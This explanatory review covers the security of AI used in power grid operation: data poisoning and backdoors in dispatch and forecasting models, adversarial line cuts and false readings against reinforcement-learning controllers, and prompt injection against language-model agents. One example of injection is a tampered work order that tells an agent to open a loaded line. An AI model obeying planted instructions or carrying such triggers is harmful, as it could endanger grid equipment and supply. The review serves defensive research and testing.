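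A different attack in the study altered test records after training. It changed 59 to 68 of the 503 records, depending on the model's settings. The study reports that a change of about 0.12% cut the nearest-neighbour model's accuracy from about 94% to 50%, but the 50% can only describe the altered records, which made up 12% to 14% of the set. Even if the model had got every altered record wrong, its accuracy on the whole set would still have been about 80%.

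The team also tried evasion attacks on a neural network that used 27 GPWR readings and was 87% accurate. Changing the readings by 1% made the network mistake some transients for normal operation, but the attacker could not make it mistake every state for every other. The team then gave 12 altered samples to a nearest-neighbour model, which misclassified seven, two of them as the attacker intended. The sample is small, but the result fits the later tests in which attackers practised on substitute models.

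In the hardware tests, a real industrial controller operated a feedwater valve in the simulated GPWR plant. When an attack reduced the valve's opening to 80% of the intended value, the plant's pump control usually compensated. When an attack held the valve in a fixed position, the reactor shut down as its power output changed. Flooding the controller with messages crashed the server that connected it to the simulator. All these attacks targeted the controller, and the team had not yet built its AI models into a working control system. The study therefore shows that attackers can copy and corrupt such models, but not what a corrupted model would do to a reactor.

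### Poisoned data for dispatch

Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, later calculated the consequences for a power grid by poisoning three neural networks that decide how much each power plant should generate. Operators often solve this problem every 15 minutes to find the cheapest schedule that meets demand and keeps plants and lines within their limits. A neural network can learn from solved examples and produce a schedule faster than conventional software, but that schedule may break a limit.

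The attacker changes the demand figures x in the training examples by an amount δ that makes the network's error L as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δ| ≤ 0.75 |x|

θ stands for the neural network's parameters and y for the correct schedule. The table shows results on a test network with 200 nodes. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest schedule that respects all limits, so zero means that the neural network's schedules broke no limits.

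| How the network deals with limits | Deviation from the optimum, before and after poisoning | Distance from a permissible schedule, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalises violations | 11% → 220% | 0.06 → 30.0 |
| Network corrects its answer step by step | 1.7% → 277% | 0.10 → 33.3 |
| Network converts every answer into a permissible one | 3.8% → 11% | 0 → 0 |

The size of these errors is a poor guide to what a realistic attack would do. The attacker knew the data and roughly how the networks worked, and could change each demand figure by up to 75%. The networks were also trained on only 200 examples. A comparison with usual demand would probably expose such changes, although Agah and colleagues considered them hard to spot because most of the figures were small. They also ran no control with random errors of the same size. The comparison between the designs is more useful.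 Poisoning made the third network's schedules more expensive but couldn't make them break the limits, because the network enforces those by calculation rather than learning them.

### A backdoor in solar and wind forecasts

*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of a backdoor from the training data to the operation of a local grid. The attack, GridTroj, targets models that forecast the next day's solar and wind output. It first identifies the hours when a wrong forecast would do the most damage. It then takes a damaging output curve from past data and adjusts it slightly so that the false forecast looks plausible. The model learns to produce this forecast whenever a small trigger appears in the recent data.

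To measure the damage, the researchers had conventional software plan the day from the forecast, then simulated the plan with the actual solar and wind output. The table gives averages for four test networks with 13 to 123 nodes. The excess is the difference between the result and the best possible result with a perfect forecast.

| Task | Excess, clean model | Excess, backdoor triggered | Limit violations, clean model | Limit violations, backdoor triggered |
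|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing losses and voltage problems | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Finding the cheapest schedule | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, with electric car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The damage is mostly financial, since violations remain below 1% on average. But one case on the 33-node network shows how it could become a supply problem. The false forecast overstated solar power, so the batteries didn't charge enough in advance, the operator had to buy electricity at peak prices, and the plan interrupted the charging of many cars. Under the assumption that the operator could not limit car charging at short notice, the software found no workable plan.

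Without the trigger, the backdoored model's average error was 4% to 16% larger than a clean model's. A tester who had both models could notice this, but a buyer usually has only the vendor's. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing at finding the poisoned data. Physical checks also found almost nothing, though they sometimes exposed two older backdoor methods, for example by finding solar output at night. One of the older methods distorted the forecast more than GridTroj did but caused less damage.

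Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as black-box, with no knowledge of the model's design or training. But their method trains the forecasting model and the trigger together, which requires control over training. The results therefore apply better to a malicious or compromised vendor than to an outsider who adds false records to a database. Even the vendor would later need a way to insert the trigger into the live data.

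### How an attacker reaches the model

A common objection is that companies protect their training systems well. An attacker who can get into them may also have easier ways to do harm, and staff can restore a damaged model from a backup. Tjhay and colleagues gave similar reasons for attacking only their AI's input. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) found far fewer studies of poisoning than of evasion in power systems and blamed this on the assumption that training is secure.

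The objection is strongest for a company that trains its own model on its own data in a closed system. Even there, an insider may have legitimate access to the labels or the model file. Data also pass through other software before training. For example, the three dispatch networks in the 2025 experiment learned from examples that one program had calculated and another had imported, and Agah and colleagues identify this transfer as a weak point. A backup helps only if someone notices the attack and knows which version is clean.

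Many energy companies don't train their own models. They may buy a finished product or adapt a pretrained model from the internet, and Spirito and colleagues think the main danger of Trojans lies in such models. A digital signature can confirm that a file comes from the vendor, but not that the vendor's training data were clean. An update can also replace the model that passed the buyer's tests, so the buyer would have to repeat them with every new version. Solar panels and batteries add more suppliers, since a different vendor may manage each data stream or forecasting model.

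When a model is retrained on operational data, an attacker can poison it by falsifying measurements, without access to the training system. False readings that pass bad data detection also enter the archive from which the model will later learn, so the attack's effects can last after the attacker has lost access to the meters. Routine retraining, which is meant to keep the model accurate, would build the error into it. A simulation can test this by leaving undetected false readings in the archive, retraining the model and then running it on days without false readings.

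The explanation tools that helped the attacker evade detectors in Sánchez Collado's tests can also help attackers poison and copy models. Companies may use these tools to meet transparency rules, and external auditors and system integrators may then see the explanations.

Federated learning gives even more people access, because several participants train a shared model on their own data and exchange only the changes to the model. This suits demand forecasting because customers don't have to hand over their consumption data. A single compromised participant has less influence on the result, but as Agah and colleagues pointed out in 2024, there are more places to attack. Every participant is also an insider. According to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), only insiders can manipulate the model's updates or plant a backdoor, though an outsider may be able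 to poison a participant's data.

In the vehicle network experiment in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), participants exchanged what they had learned directly with their neighbours. Flipped labels at some participants gradually corrupted the models of others several steps away. When the attacker flipped every label at the 70 most accurate participants, average accuracy fell to 53%, about as good as guessing. A real attacker might not know which participants are the most accurate, so a test for an energy company should also include attacks on randomly chosen ones.

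## How well do AI controllers hold up under simulated attack?

An attacker who can't tamper with a controller's training can still attack it in operation by damaging the grid it runs or falsifying the data it receives. In simulations, reinforcement learning agents that had won grid-operation contests lost control of the grid within hours when an attacker cut lines. Retraining on simulated attacks restored part of the lost performance, and nearly all of it in one 2026 test, but in another case it made the controller worse at routine operation.

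### A power grid as a contest

Most tests on transmission grids use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. It became the platform for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests held from 2019 to 2023. Teams submitted AI agents that had to keep a simulated grid running without overloading its lines.

The agent makes a decision every five simulated minutes. Its inputs are the load on each line, the output of each power plant, customer demand and how the equipment is connected. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists four kinds of action: switching a line on or off, rearranging the connections inside a substation, changing the output of power plants and, where the grid has them, using batteries. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors where lines, plants and customers connect.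 Moving some connections to the second busbar splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes.

Switching costs almost nothing, while power plants have to be paid to change their output. But choosing a switch is difficult because there are so many options. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible rearrangements for a substation with seven connected elements and more than 65,000 for some larger ones. Most contest agents therefore choose from a shortlist. Since the first contest, they have also usually done nothing until the load on the most heavily loaded line passes a set threshold.

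Other rules imitate the limits of real equipment. After switching a line or substation, the agent must wait before switching it again. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically, which pushes its power onto other lines and can start a cascade. The agent may simulate what an action would do to the present grid, but it doesn't know future demand or weather. The run ends as soon as a substation can no longer supply its customers.

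*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first contest, which rewarded spare capacity on the lines. The later score measures operating cost on a scale from -100 to 100. In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent gets -100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that never acts, 80 for completing the scenario, and up to 100 if it also cuts costs further. The 2020 ranking averaged the scores from 24 simulated weeks.

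Without an attacker, an AI agent can now keep the smallest contest grid running almost all the time. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent that kept this 14-substation grid running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week scenario, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. The agent plans ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Siemens used to attack SPADES. Training worked best when the agent observed only the line loads. Having no other readings to check these against might make the agent easier to deceive, but they tested it only on true data.

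### Attacks on the grid

An attack on the grid disconnects lines, and the agent has to cope with damage it can observe, as it would after a storm. An attack on the agent's observations changes only the readings, so any harm comes from the agent's own decisions. An agent trained to handle the first kind of attack has not necessarily learned anything about handling the second.

The contests used the first kind. In the 2020 robustness contest, a program called the opponent cut one of ten lines for four hours, once every 24 hours. It chose the time at random and favoured lines that were more heavily loaded than usual. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) tested agents from this contest and an earlier one on both contests' scenarios, which differed mainly in whether the opponent was present.

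| Agent | Trained for the contest with an opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Huawei | yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| State Grid of China | yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | no | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Simple rule: reconnect lost lines | no | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The agent that scored best in quiet conditions came third under attack. The agent from the earlier contest lost two-thirds of its score. This suggests that training with an opponent helps, although Omnes and colleagues caution that they had only one strong agent of this kind.

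Another test measured how well each agent prepared for the loss of a line. At every step, it simulated losing each attackable line in turn and checked whether another line would overload, giving most weight to the worst cases. Baidu's agent was again clearly the best. Huawei's did little better than the simple reconnection rule, even though its contest score was almost five times the rule's. The test measures the state of the grid before the agent can respond, whereas the contest score also rewards a good response. An agent may therefore survive attacks by reacting well while leaving the grid exposed until it reacts, which is risky if the attacker can also delay the agent's commands.

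*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), on the following year's contest, explains that the opponent had to be unpredictable and equally aggressive towards all participants, but not so aggressive that the contest became unrealistic or put people off. It still cut only one line at a time. Newer work also tests agents against opponents. The one in RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues developed with system operators from France, Britain and Germany, disconnects random lines. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes an opponent on a 118-substation grid. Opponents are also useful in training because an agent otherwise sees the same recorded situations repeatedly, as Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero point out in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025).

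### A learned attacker against the contest winners

In 2021, researchers replaced the random opponent with one that learned where to strike. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, kept the grid agent fixed and trained an adversary to make its expected total reward as small as possible:

minimise over θ′: J(θ, θ′) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

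Here θ stands for the parameters of the grid agent, θ′ for those of the adversary and r for the grid agent's reward at each step. The reward rises as the grid's operating cost falls, and it is zero in a blackout. The adversary could cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, from a list of roughly a sixth of all lines. Pan and colleagues kept lines off this list if losing one would black out the grid at once. Each run lasted at most 864 steps, or three days.

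They attacked the winners of both 2020 contests. One was an agent from the South Korean university KAIST, which won the contest that did not include an opponent, and the other was Baidu's agent, which they call PARL. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, with the mean reward in brackets on a scale where 0 again stands for an agent that never acts. The table omits PARL's rewards because they use a different scale.

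| Attack | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 (73.8) | 738 (41.2) | 864 |
| Random lines | 343 (19.0) | 55 (-67.6) | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 (18.9) | 44 (-69.7) | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 (-15.4) | 35 (-80.8) | 7 |

On the small grid, random cuts shortened the average run from nearly 68 hours to 29, and the learned adversary shortened it to 13. On the larger grid, the learned adversary brought down the KAIST agent in about three hours and PARL in 35 minutes, usually with a single cut.

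However, random cuts alone caused 72% of the total loss of steps on the small grid, and 97% and 89% on the larger one. The agents' main weakness was therefore in coping with frequent line losses, however the lines were chosen. PARL had trained with an opponent that struck only once a day, compared with almost six times a day in these tests. Van der Sar and colleagues note that real transmission operators normally run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single component, so these figures reflect how the agents run a grid rather than how easily a national grid fails.

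Keeping the agent secret would not have protected it much. Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against the KAIST agent, then tested it on NANYANG, the third-placed agent from the same contest. NANYANG's survival fell from 451 steps to 98. It lasted longer, 186 steps, against an adversary trained on NANYANG itself. They conclude that the adversary learns which lines are critical to the grid, not just the quirks of one agent.

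They also conclude that the KAIST agent, though much better than NANYANG when not under attack, is more brittle. The evidence for this is mixed. The KAIST agent lasted only 18 steps against the KAIST adversary, but that adversary had been trained against it. Against an adversary trained on a third, weak agent, it earned less reward than NANYANG but survived slightly longer, 444 steps to 409.

Peter and Korkali (2024) later reported much better survival in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They gave their agent one strategy for normal operation and another for when a line is close to its limit. They raised the load on the 14-substation grid by 25%, removed up to five lines at the start and let an opponent attack at every step. The agent survived 95 to 99 of 100 steps on average, while the grid without an agent survived 70 steps with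 one line removed and less than one step with five removed. But a grid with no agent is a weak baseline. The agent also did slightly better with five lines removed than with one, which is hard to explain and makes the result less convincing.

### Attacks on what the agent observes

The AI4REALNET study by Tjhay and colleagues is the most systematic test of the second kind of attack. They ran a baseline agent that comes with Grid2Op on the 14-substation grid. Three perturbation agents altered the baseline agent's readings of generation, demand and line flows without changing the grid itself.

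The random one imitates failures of SCADA or state estimation. At each step, it starts a new fault with a probability between 20% and 100%.

The gradient-based one tries to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive. It estimates how the score L of that action depends on each reading sᵢ by raising and lowering the reading by 0.01:

gᵢ = [L(sᵢ + 0.01) − L(sᵢ − 0.01)] / 0.02

It then moves every reading in the direction that lowers the score, repeats the calculation several times and keeps each reading within 10% of its true value. It does this at every step.

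The learned attacker chooses when and how to attack. It can replace a few readings with zero or a very large number, or calculate changes of up to 10% that steer the agent towards a particular wrong action. It is rewarded for the harm it does to the agent's performance over time. Setting readings to zero may be especially effective against an agent that acts only above a load threshold, because an overloaded line that reads zero looks idle.

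Tjhay and colleagues measure the effect by robustness, which is how well the agent performs while its inputs are perturbed, and resilience, which is how it recovers after its performance has dropped. The table gives their main formulas in simplified notation, where R is the reward at a step, a is the agent's action, and s is the state of the grid. The labels u and p mark the unperturbed and perturbed runs.

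| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Reward loss | ΣRᵘ − ΣRᵖ | Robustness: total loss of performance |
| Changed actions | number of steps with aᵖ ≠ aᵘ | Robustness: how often false data change a decision |
| Survival | number of steps with s in the permitted states | Robustness: time until the grid fails |
| Degradation time | t_min − t_start | Resilience: time from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward |
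| Recovery time | t_max − t_min | Resilience: time from the lowest reward to the highest one after it |
| Area between the reward curves | ∫(Rᵖ − Rᵘ) dt | Resilience: depth and length of the drop together |

A hypothetical example shows why both are necessary. During a ten-hour disturbance, controller A earns 10% less reward than normal, and the loss continues for another ten hours before ending abruptly. Controller B earns 60% less for one hour, then returns to normal while the disturbance continues. A loses the equivalent of two hours' reward and B only 0.6 hours', so B is more resilient. But if a 60% drop means that a line overloads and disconnects, A is the safer choice.

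The next table shows results averaged over 35 runs. The percentages are the probability of a new random fault at each step. Similarity compares a changed action with the original, where 1 means the two are identical. The last row measures recovery by the state of the grid instead of the reward.

| Measure | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Gradient-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
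| Changed actions per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of changed actions | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Degradation time, steps | 479 | 436 | 453 | 480 | 431 | 476 | 424 |
| Recovery time, steps | 527 | 481 | 411 | 393 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Area between reward curves per 1,000 steps | 47 | 146 | 55 | 111 | 78 | 10 | 109 |
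| Recovery time of the grid's state, steps | 331 | 339 | 321 | 288 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |

The learned attacker changed about one decision in 20, yet survival, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30% of their undisturbed values. Constant random faults changed about one decision in 30 and did far less harm. A few badly timed wrong decisions can do serious harm, although the learned attacker's looser limits probably also contributed to the damage.

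The gradient-based attack changed fewer decisions than even the mildest random faults. Tjhay and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent withstands the attack well, but the attack could equally be weak. Lowering the score of the best action changes the decision only if another action then scores higher, and an agent that mostly does nothing has few decisions to change. Reward per action rose above 120% of normal, which means the agent earned about the same total reward with fewer actions.

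The resilience figures only make sense together with survival, because a blackout ends the run and no further drops can be counted. This makes the learned attacker look the mildest of all when judged by the number of drops. The state of the grid gives a clearer warning. It took 1,057 steps, or more than three and a half days, to recover from the learned attacks, compared with about a day after random faults.

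The definition of recovery is also debatable, since the recovery period ends at the highest later reward, not at the return to normal. A controller that returned to normal within an hour but had an exceptionally good hour three days later would appear to have recovered slowly. The area between the curves rises from 47 to 146 and then falls to 55 as random faults become more frequent, so chance seems to affect it heavily. A buyer comparing two products on such figures would need more runs and an estimate of the random variation.

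Tjhay and colleagues also looked for weak spots by counting how often a large change to a particular reading coincided with a change in the controller's decision. The most sensitive readings were power flows and the demand at one substation. An operator could use these results to decide which meters to protect first.

### When a small lie does more harm than a large one

The 2024 battery tests by Broda-Milian and colleagues show how much an attacker gives up to stay hidden. The next table gives the results for the agent that chose from a fixed set of charging rates. A value of 1 is the building's consumption without the AI, so the agent saves 12% when it is not under attack.

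| Attack | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Jumps in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Any wrong action (two methods) | 0.91 and 0.93 | 0.96 and 1.01 | 1.27 and 1.33 |
| Worst action at every step | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The first two attacks did not wipe out the agent's savings. The strongest attack required temperature readings that were wrong by several degrees at every step, an error that anyone could detect with a thermometer.

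Broda-Milian and colleagues then designed an intermediate attack, which tries only to turn charging into discharging or the reverse, rather than to force the worst action. They tested it on an agent that could choose any charging rate, and the attacker could shift each reading by up to 5% of its range. The attack reversed 96% of the decisions and raised consumption to 1.24. An ordinary attack with the same limit reversed 27% and raised consumption to 1.02.

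A version designed to be hard to detect reduced the limit to 3%, left solar output and the time of day unchanged, and ruled out impossible values such as negative sunshine. Consumption still rose by nearly 10%. Random noise had no significant effect on the agent with fixed rates, even at 20% of the range. The harm here came from the attacker's skill, whereas random cuts did most of the damage in the line-cutting tests.

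For the agent with fixed rates, the hidden attack added 0.025 to consumption and the obvious one added 2.39, so the hidden attack would have to run for about 96 days to waste as much electricity as the obvious one wastes in a day. It could last that long if staff blame the weather for a 3% rise in bills, whereas a large error prompts them to switch the AI off, which stops the harm.

A test at the National Laboratory of the Rockies extended this comparison to faster control. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) examines an RL agent that keeps voltage and frequency stable in a microgrid that runs on its own. The simulated attacks included false sensor data, triggered backdoors, reward poisoning and combined attacks that falsified both the agent's readings and its commands. The researchers measured lost reward, voltage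 and frequency deviations, and an overall stability index.

Large false readings prevented the controller from observing the microgrid, but operators could easily detect them. Subtle changes that depended on the state of the microgrid, or that altered the reward, significantly worsened control without triggering alerts from conventional monitoring. An attacker can time a state-dependent change for when the microgrid is already under strain and a small error matters most. A corrupted reward is even harder to detect from the measurements, because they are all correct and the agent has learned to optimize for the wrong outcome.

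The combined attacks had severe effects and made voltage and frequency temporarily unstable. Falsified readings can hide what a falsified command has done, so the agent gets no signal to correct it. Noticing a large attack may not help either, because voltage and frequency can leave their safe range before anyone reacts. Operators have more time when an attack only makes a battery waste electricity.

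Controllers made up of several agents give an attacker more channels to target. *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) examines two attack scenarios on a simulated microgrid in which reinforcement-learning agents jointly control the voltage through six inverter-connected energy sources. Taher and Sarwat say the weaknesses that come from shared measurements, messages and rewards are not yet well understood.

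### What the defences cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the agent practises under attack. Pan and colleagues trained the KAIST agent normally for 100 rounds, then against a fixed attacker for another 100. The table shows the average steps survived on the 36-substation grid, with the mean reward in brackets.

| Trained against | No attack | Random cuts | Learned adversary |
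|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 738 (41.2) | 65 (-72.1) | 46 (-76.5) |
| Random cuts | 746 (42.2) | 102 (-60.2) | 24 (-85.7) |
| Learned adversary | 864 (56.3) | 308 (-24.1) | 333 (-39.0) |

Practising against the learned adversary increased the agent's survival time under that adversary's attacks from about four hours to 28. The agent also improved in runs without attacks, completing all of them. Another agent trained just as much against random cuts but barely improved, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. That second agent even did worse against the learned adversary than before, which suggests that training against a weak adversary can give false confidence.

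The recovery was only partial. Under attack, the retrained agent survived 39% of the three days, and its reward remained well below that of an agent that does nothing on an undisturbed grid. Pan and colleagues left training the agent and adversary in turn to future work. An adversary trained against the retrained agent might find other lines to cut.

In 2026, Chung and Zhang reported a more complete recovery for voltage control when an attacker falsifies readings. They retrained one version of their controller on the one-step attack and another on the refined attack, then tested each version against both attacks.

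| Trained on | Reward without attack | Violations under one-step attack | Violations under refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | -7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| One-step attack | -6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Refined attack | -6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Training on the stronger attack also protected against the weaker one, but not the other way round. Performance without an attack improved slightly. The original controller had caused 650 voltage violations without any attack, more than the retrained ones did under attack, so part of the gain probably comes from better training in general. Chung and Zhang also suggest this, saying that attacks make the agent explore more situations. They used the same limit on false readings in testing as in training, so their results don't show what a less restricted attacker could do.

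The violation counts don't measure wear on equipment. The best controller switched devices 8.7 times per hour under the one-step attack and 6.2 times under the refined one. Switching wears out voltage regulators and capacitor banks, so an attacker who can't push the voltage out of range might still shorten their life.

Broda-Milian and colleagues had a less favourable result in 2024. They retrained the battery agent against a learned attacker, and every attack then did less additional harm. But the retrained agent used more electricity than the original on ordinary days, and its total consumption was also higher under the weaker attacks. They advise against this defence for a single home but think it could make sense for a large storage plant, where an attack could affect the wider grid.

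The three studies differ in what the agent can learn from its training. Line cuts teach it to handle real emergencies, which is useful even when there is no attack. False readings teach it to rely less on its data, so it performs worse when the data are correct. The size of the errors probably matters too. In the battery training, the attacker could shift the reported charge by 32% of its range and the electricity price by 52%, which made almost all of the agent's data unreliable. Developers should therefore base the limits of the training attack on what a real attacker could change.

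Restricting the battery agent to a fixed set of charging rates made it more robust, and it performed almost as well in normal operation as the agent that could choose any rate. Broda-Milian and colleagues found no trade-off for the added robustness. An attacker who imitated the agent from past data had to shift its readings by about 13% of their range to cancel its savings, compared with 6% for the agent with a free choice. Small errors in the readings often leave the restricted agent choosing the same rate. Fixed rates suit a battery better than a device that needs fine adjustment.

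The learning method can also matter. In 2026, Haider and colleagues used two methods to train the agent that controls ROAM's sensor shuffling and tested both against an adaptive attacker. One method let fewer hidden attacks through on the 14- and 57-node networks, but the two performed almost equally on the 118-node network. A developer can't assume that the best method on a small test grid will also be the best on a large one.

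Another approach is to correct suspicious readings before the agent uses them. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* (Wan et al., 2022) proposes a defence that adjusts each observation according to how far it differs from the previous one. But in the battery tests, although the jumps between readings clearly revealed the hidden attack over a whole year, about 98% of the individual jumps were within the normal range. A threshold strict enough to catch them quickly would also reject many genuine readings.

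## How are language models and AI agents tested for use in grid operations?

Unlike a reinforcement learning controller, which takes only numbers as input, a language model also processes work orders, alarm notes and manuals, so anyone who can write in one of these can try to give it instructions. Testers therefore plant an instruction in a document, let the model work on a simulated grid and count how often it recommends or does something unsafe. They repeat the runs without the planted instruction to measure how often this happens without an attack. In the few tests on energy tasks so far, checks outside the model stopped most attacks when they had correct data. None of these tests measured how often a human operator would catch bad advice.

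### How an agent reaches the grid

A language model only produces text. Other software turns it into an agent by fetching documents for it and running the tools named in its output. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an agent built for a model of the Greek transmission grid. Of its nine tools, two find and retrieve measurements, two read notifications, one describes the network's layout, two run simulations and two start forecasts. The language model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as the hour to simulate, and conventional software does the calculation.

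An agent with a switching tool could also send commands. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker alters a work order so that it tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is correctly formatted, but opening the line would shift its power onto other lines and overload them. The table traces the instruction through the system.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop it |
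|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The altered work order arrives from a contractor | Comparing the order with the contractor's original |
| Retrieval | An operator asks about the code, and the software adds the order to the model's input | Leaving out documents from unverified senders |
| Reasoning | The model takes the sentence as part of its task | Training or prompts that teach the model to distrust instructions in documents |
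| Tool call | The model asks to open the line | Blocking tools that this task doesn't need |
| Physical check | The software prepares the command | Simulating the command first and rejecting it if a line would overload |
| Review | The operator sees a recommendation to open the line | Checking the recommendation against independent information |

Removing every instruction from the documents would not work, because a genuine work order consists of instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that real agents often have to act on what they read, such as a configuration file. The physical check avoids this problem because it tests the command, whatever text led to it. However, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) found that most earlier systems relied on a simulator's results without a separate verification step.

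### Stormbreaker: changing the test as well as the model

The Stormbreaker testbed of July 2026 extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the usual way of testing language models, which gives several models the same fixed set of tasks. This allows a fair comparison but varies only the model, while the result also depends on the system's instructions, the user's prompt, any guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the environment. A model that does well on a fixed benchmark may therefore do badly in a control room where these differ.

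Stormbreaker offers two methods. In one, configuration transfer, the tester changes one or more of these components in a controlled way and measures the effect. Suppose a utility wants to test an assistant that advises on maintenance. A work order calls for disconnecting a line, which would overload its neighbour, so the assistant should advise refusing it. The tampered version adds a sentence saying that the assistant needn't check the neighbouring line. The utility changes one component at a time and runs each combination, say, 100 times.

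| Change from the baseline | Unsafe advice, genuine order | Unsafe advice, tampered order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 24 | 21 |
| Prompt: treat documents only as information | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Tools: add a power flow simulator | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Environment: 50 active alarms instead of 5 | 9 | 31 | 22 |

The simulator helps more than the new prompt. The assistant gives more bad advice when there are many alarms, but the attack adds only slightly more bad advice than it did with fewer alarms, so the extra errors are mainly a reliability problem. The table doesn't show how well the new prompt and the simulator would work together. Testing every combination of three options for each of six components would take 729 tests, whereas changing one component at a time takes only 13.

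In limit discovery, the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. Here the utility could keep the simulator and add forged documents that support the false instruction. It would decide in advance that more than 10 unsafe answers in 100 runs counts as failure.

| Forged documents | Unsafe advice in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 28 |

The assistant fails with four planted documents. The result for three is uncertain, because 9 failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5% to 16%. The utility should repeat that step. It also has to assess how hard it would be to plant four documents. If all work orders arrive through one contractor's account, an attacker may need only one stolen password.

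The department intends Stormbreaker for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and research laboratories, which can also use it to study how useful AI would be to an attacker. The launch announcement included no test results. Fixed tests are still useful for comparing products.

### Attacks on documents and operator teams

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), the largest of the recent tests, deals with industrial documents in general. In that test, 1,953 of 3,000 injected instructions (65.1%) succeeded. In predictive maintenance, the task closest to energy, instructions to falsify the result succeeded in 97% of trials, while instructions to suppress information succeeded in 27%. An attacker may find it easier to insert a false finding than to hide a real one. But the models only produced documents, so the success rate doesn't measure how many of the errors would have damaged equipment.

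*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) measured the consequences of attacks on AI agents in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents, all using the same language model, played the operating team. Posing as, for example, a regulator, a manager or a supplier, the attacker sent them up to ten messages per session and saw part of the effect after each one. An attack succeeded if the simulator determined that the plant had lost a critical safety function.

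Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% |

Attacks succeeded at similar rates against the four models, but the models had different weaknesses. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. In a separate test with newly generated attacks, the success rates were much higher and the models ranked differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 37.5% of its sessions, compared with 23.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. The two tests also differed in other ways, but a low failure rate on recorded attacks is weak evidence of how a model would perform against an attacker who responds to it.

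A defence that relied on a language model could make attacks more likely to succeed. With ten guardrails on and the plant in a steady state, Lee and colleagues added an agent that advised the team on safety. Successful attacks fell from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4 mini but rose from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, whose adviser approved many requests from attackers posing as authorities. Each figure comes from only 72 sessions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A utility should still repeat such a test when it changes the model, even if it keeps the same guardrails. The plant was a simplified text simulation, and the results are more informative about how agents handle pressure than about reactors.

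### Permissions and physical checks

Mylonas and colleagues put their checks in a control layer outside the model. The layer blocks tools that are not on an approved list, limits the number of steps and holds certain actions until an operator approves them. It also copies every number in an answer directly from the software that calculated it. They tested four models with 12 to 35 billion parameters on 118 tasks, three times each. The tasks included 12 types of attack, and the layer enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs. A longer series with one of the models produced 15 calls to a forbidden tool under attack, and the layer blocked them all.

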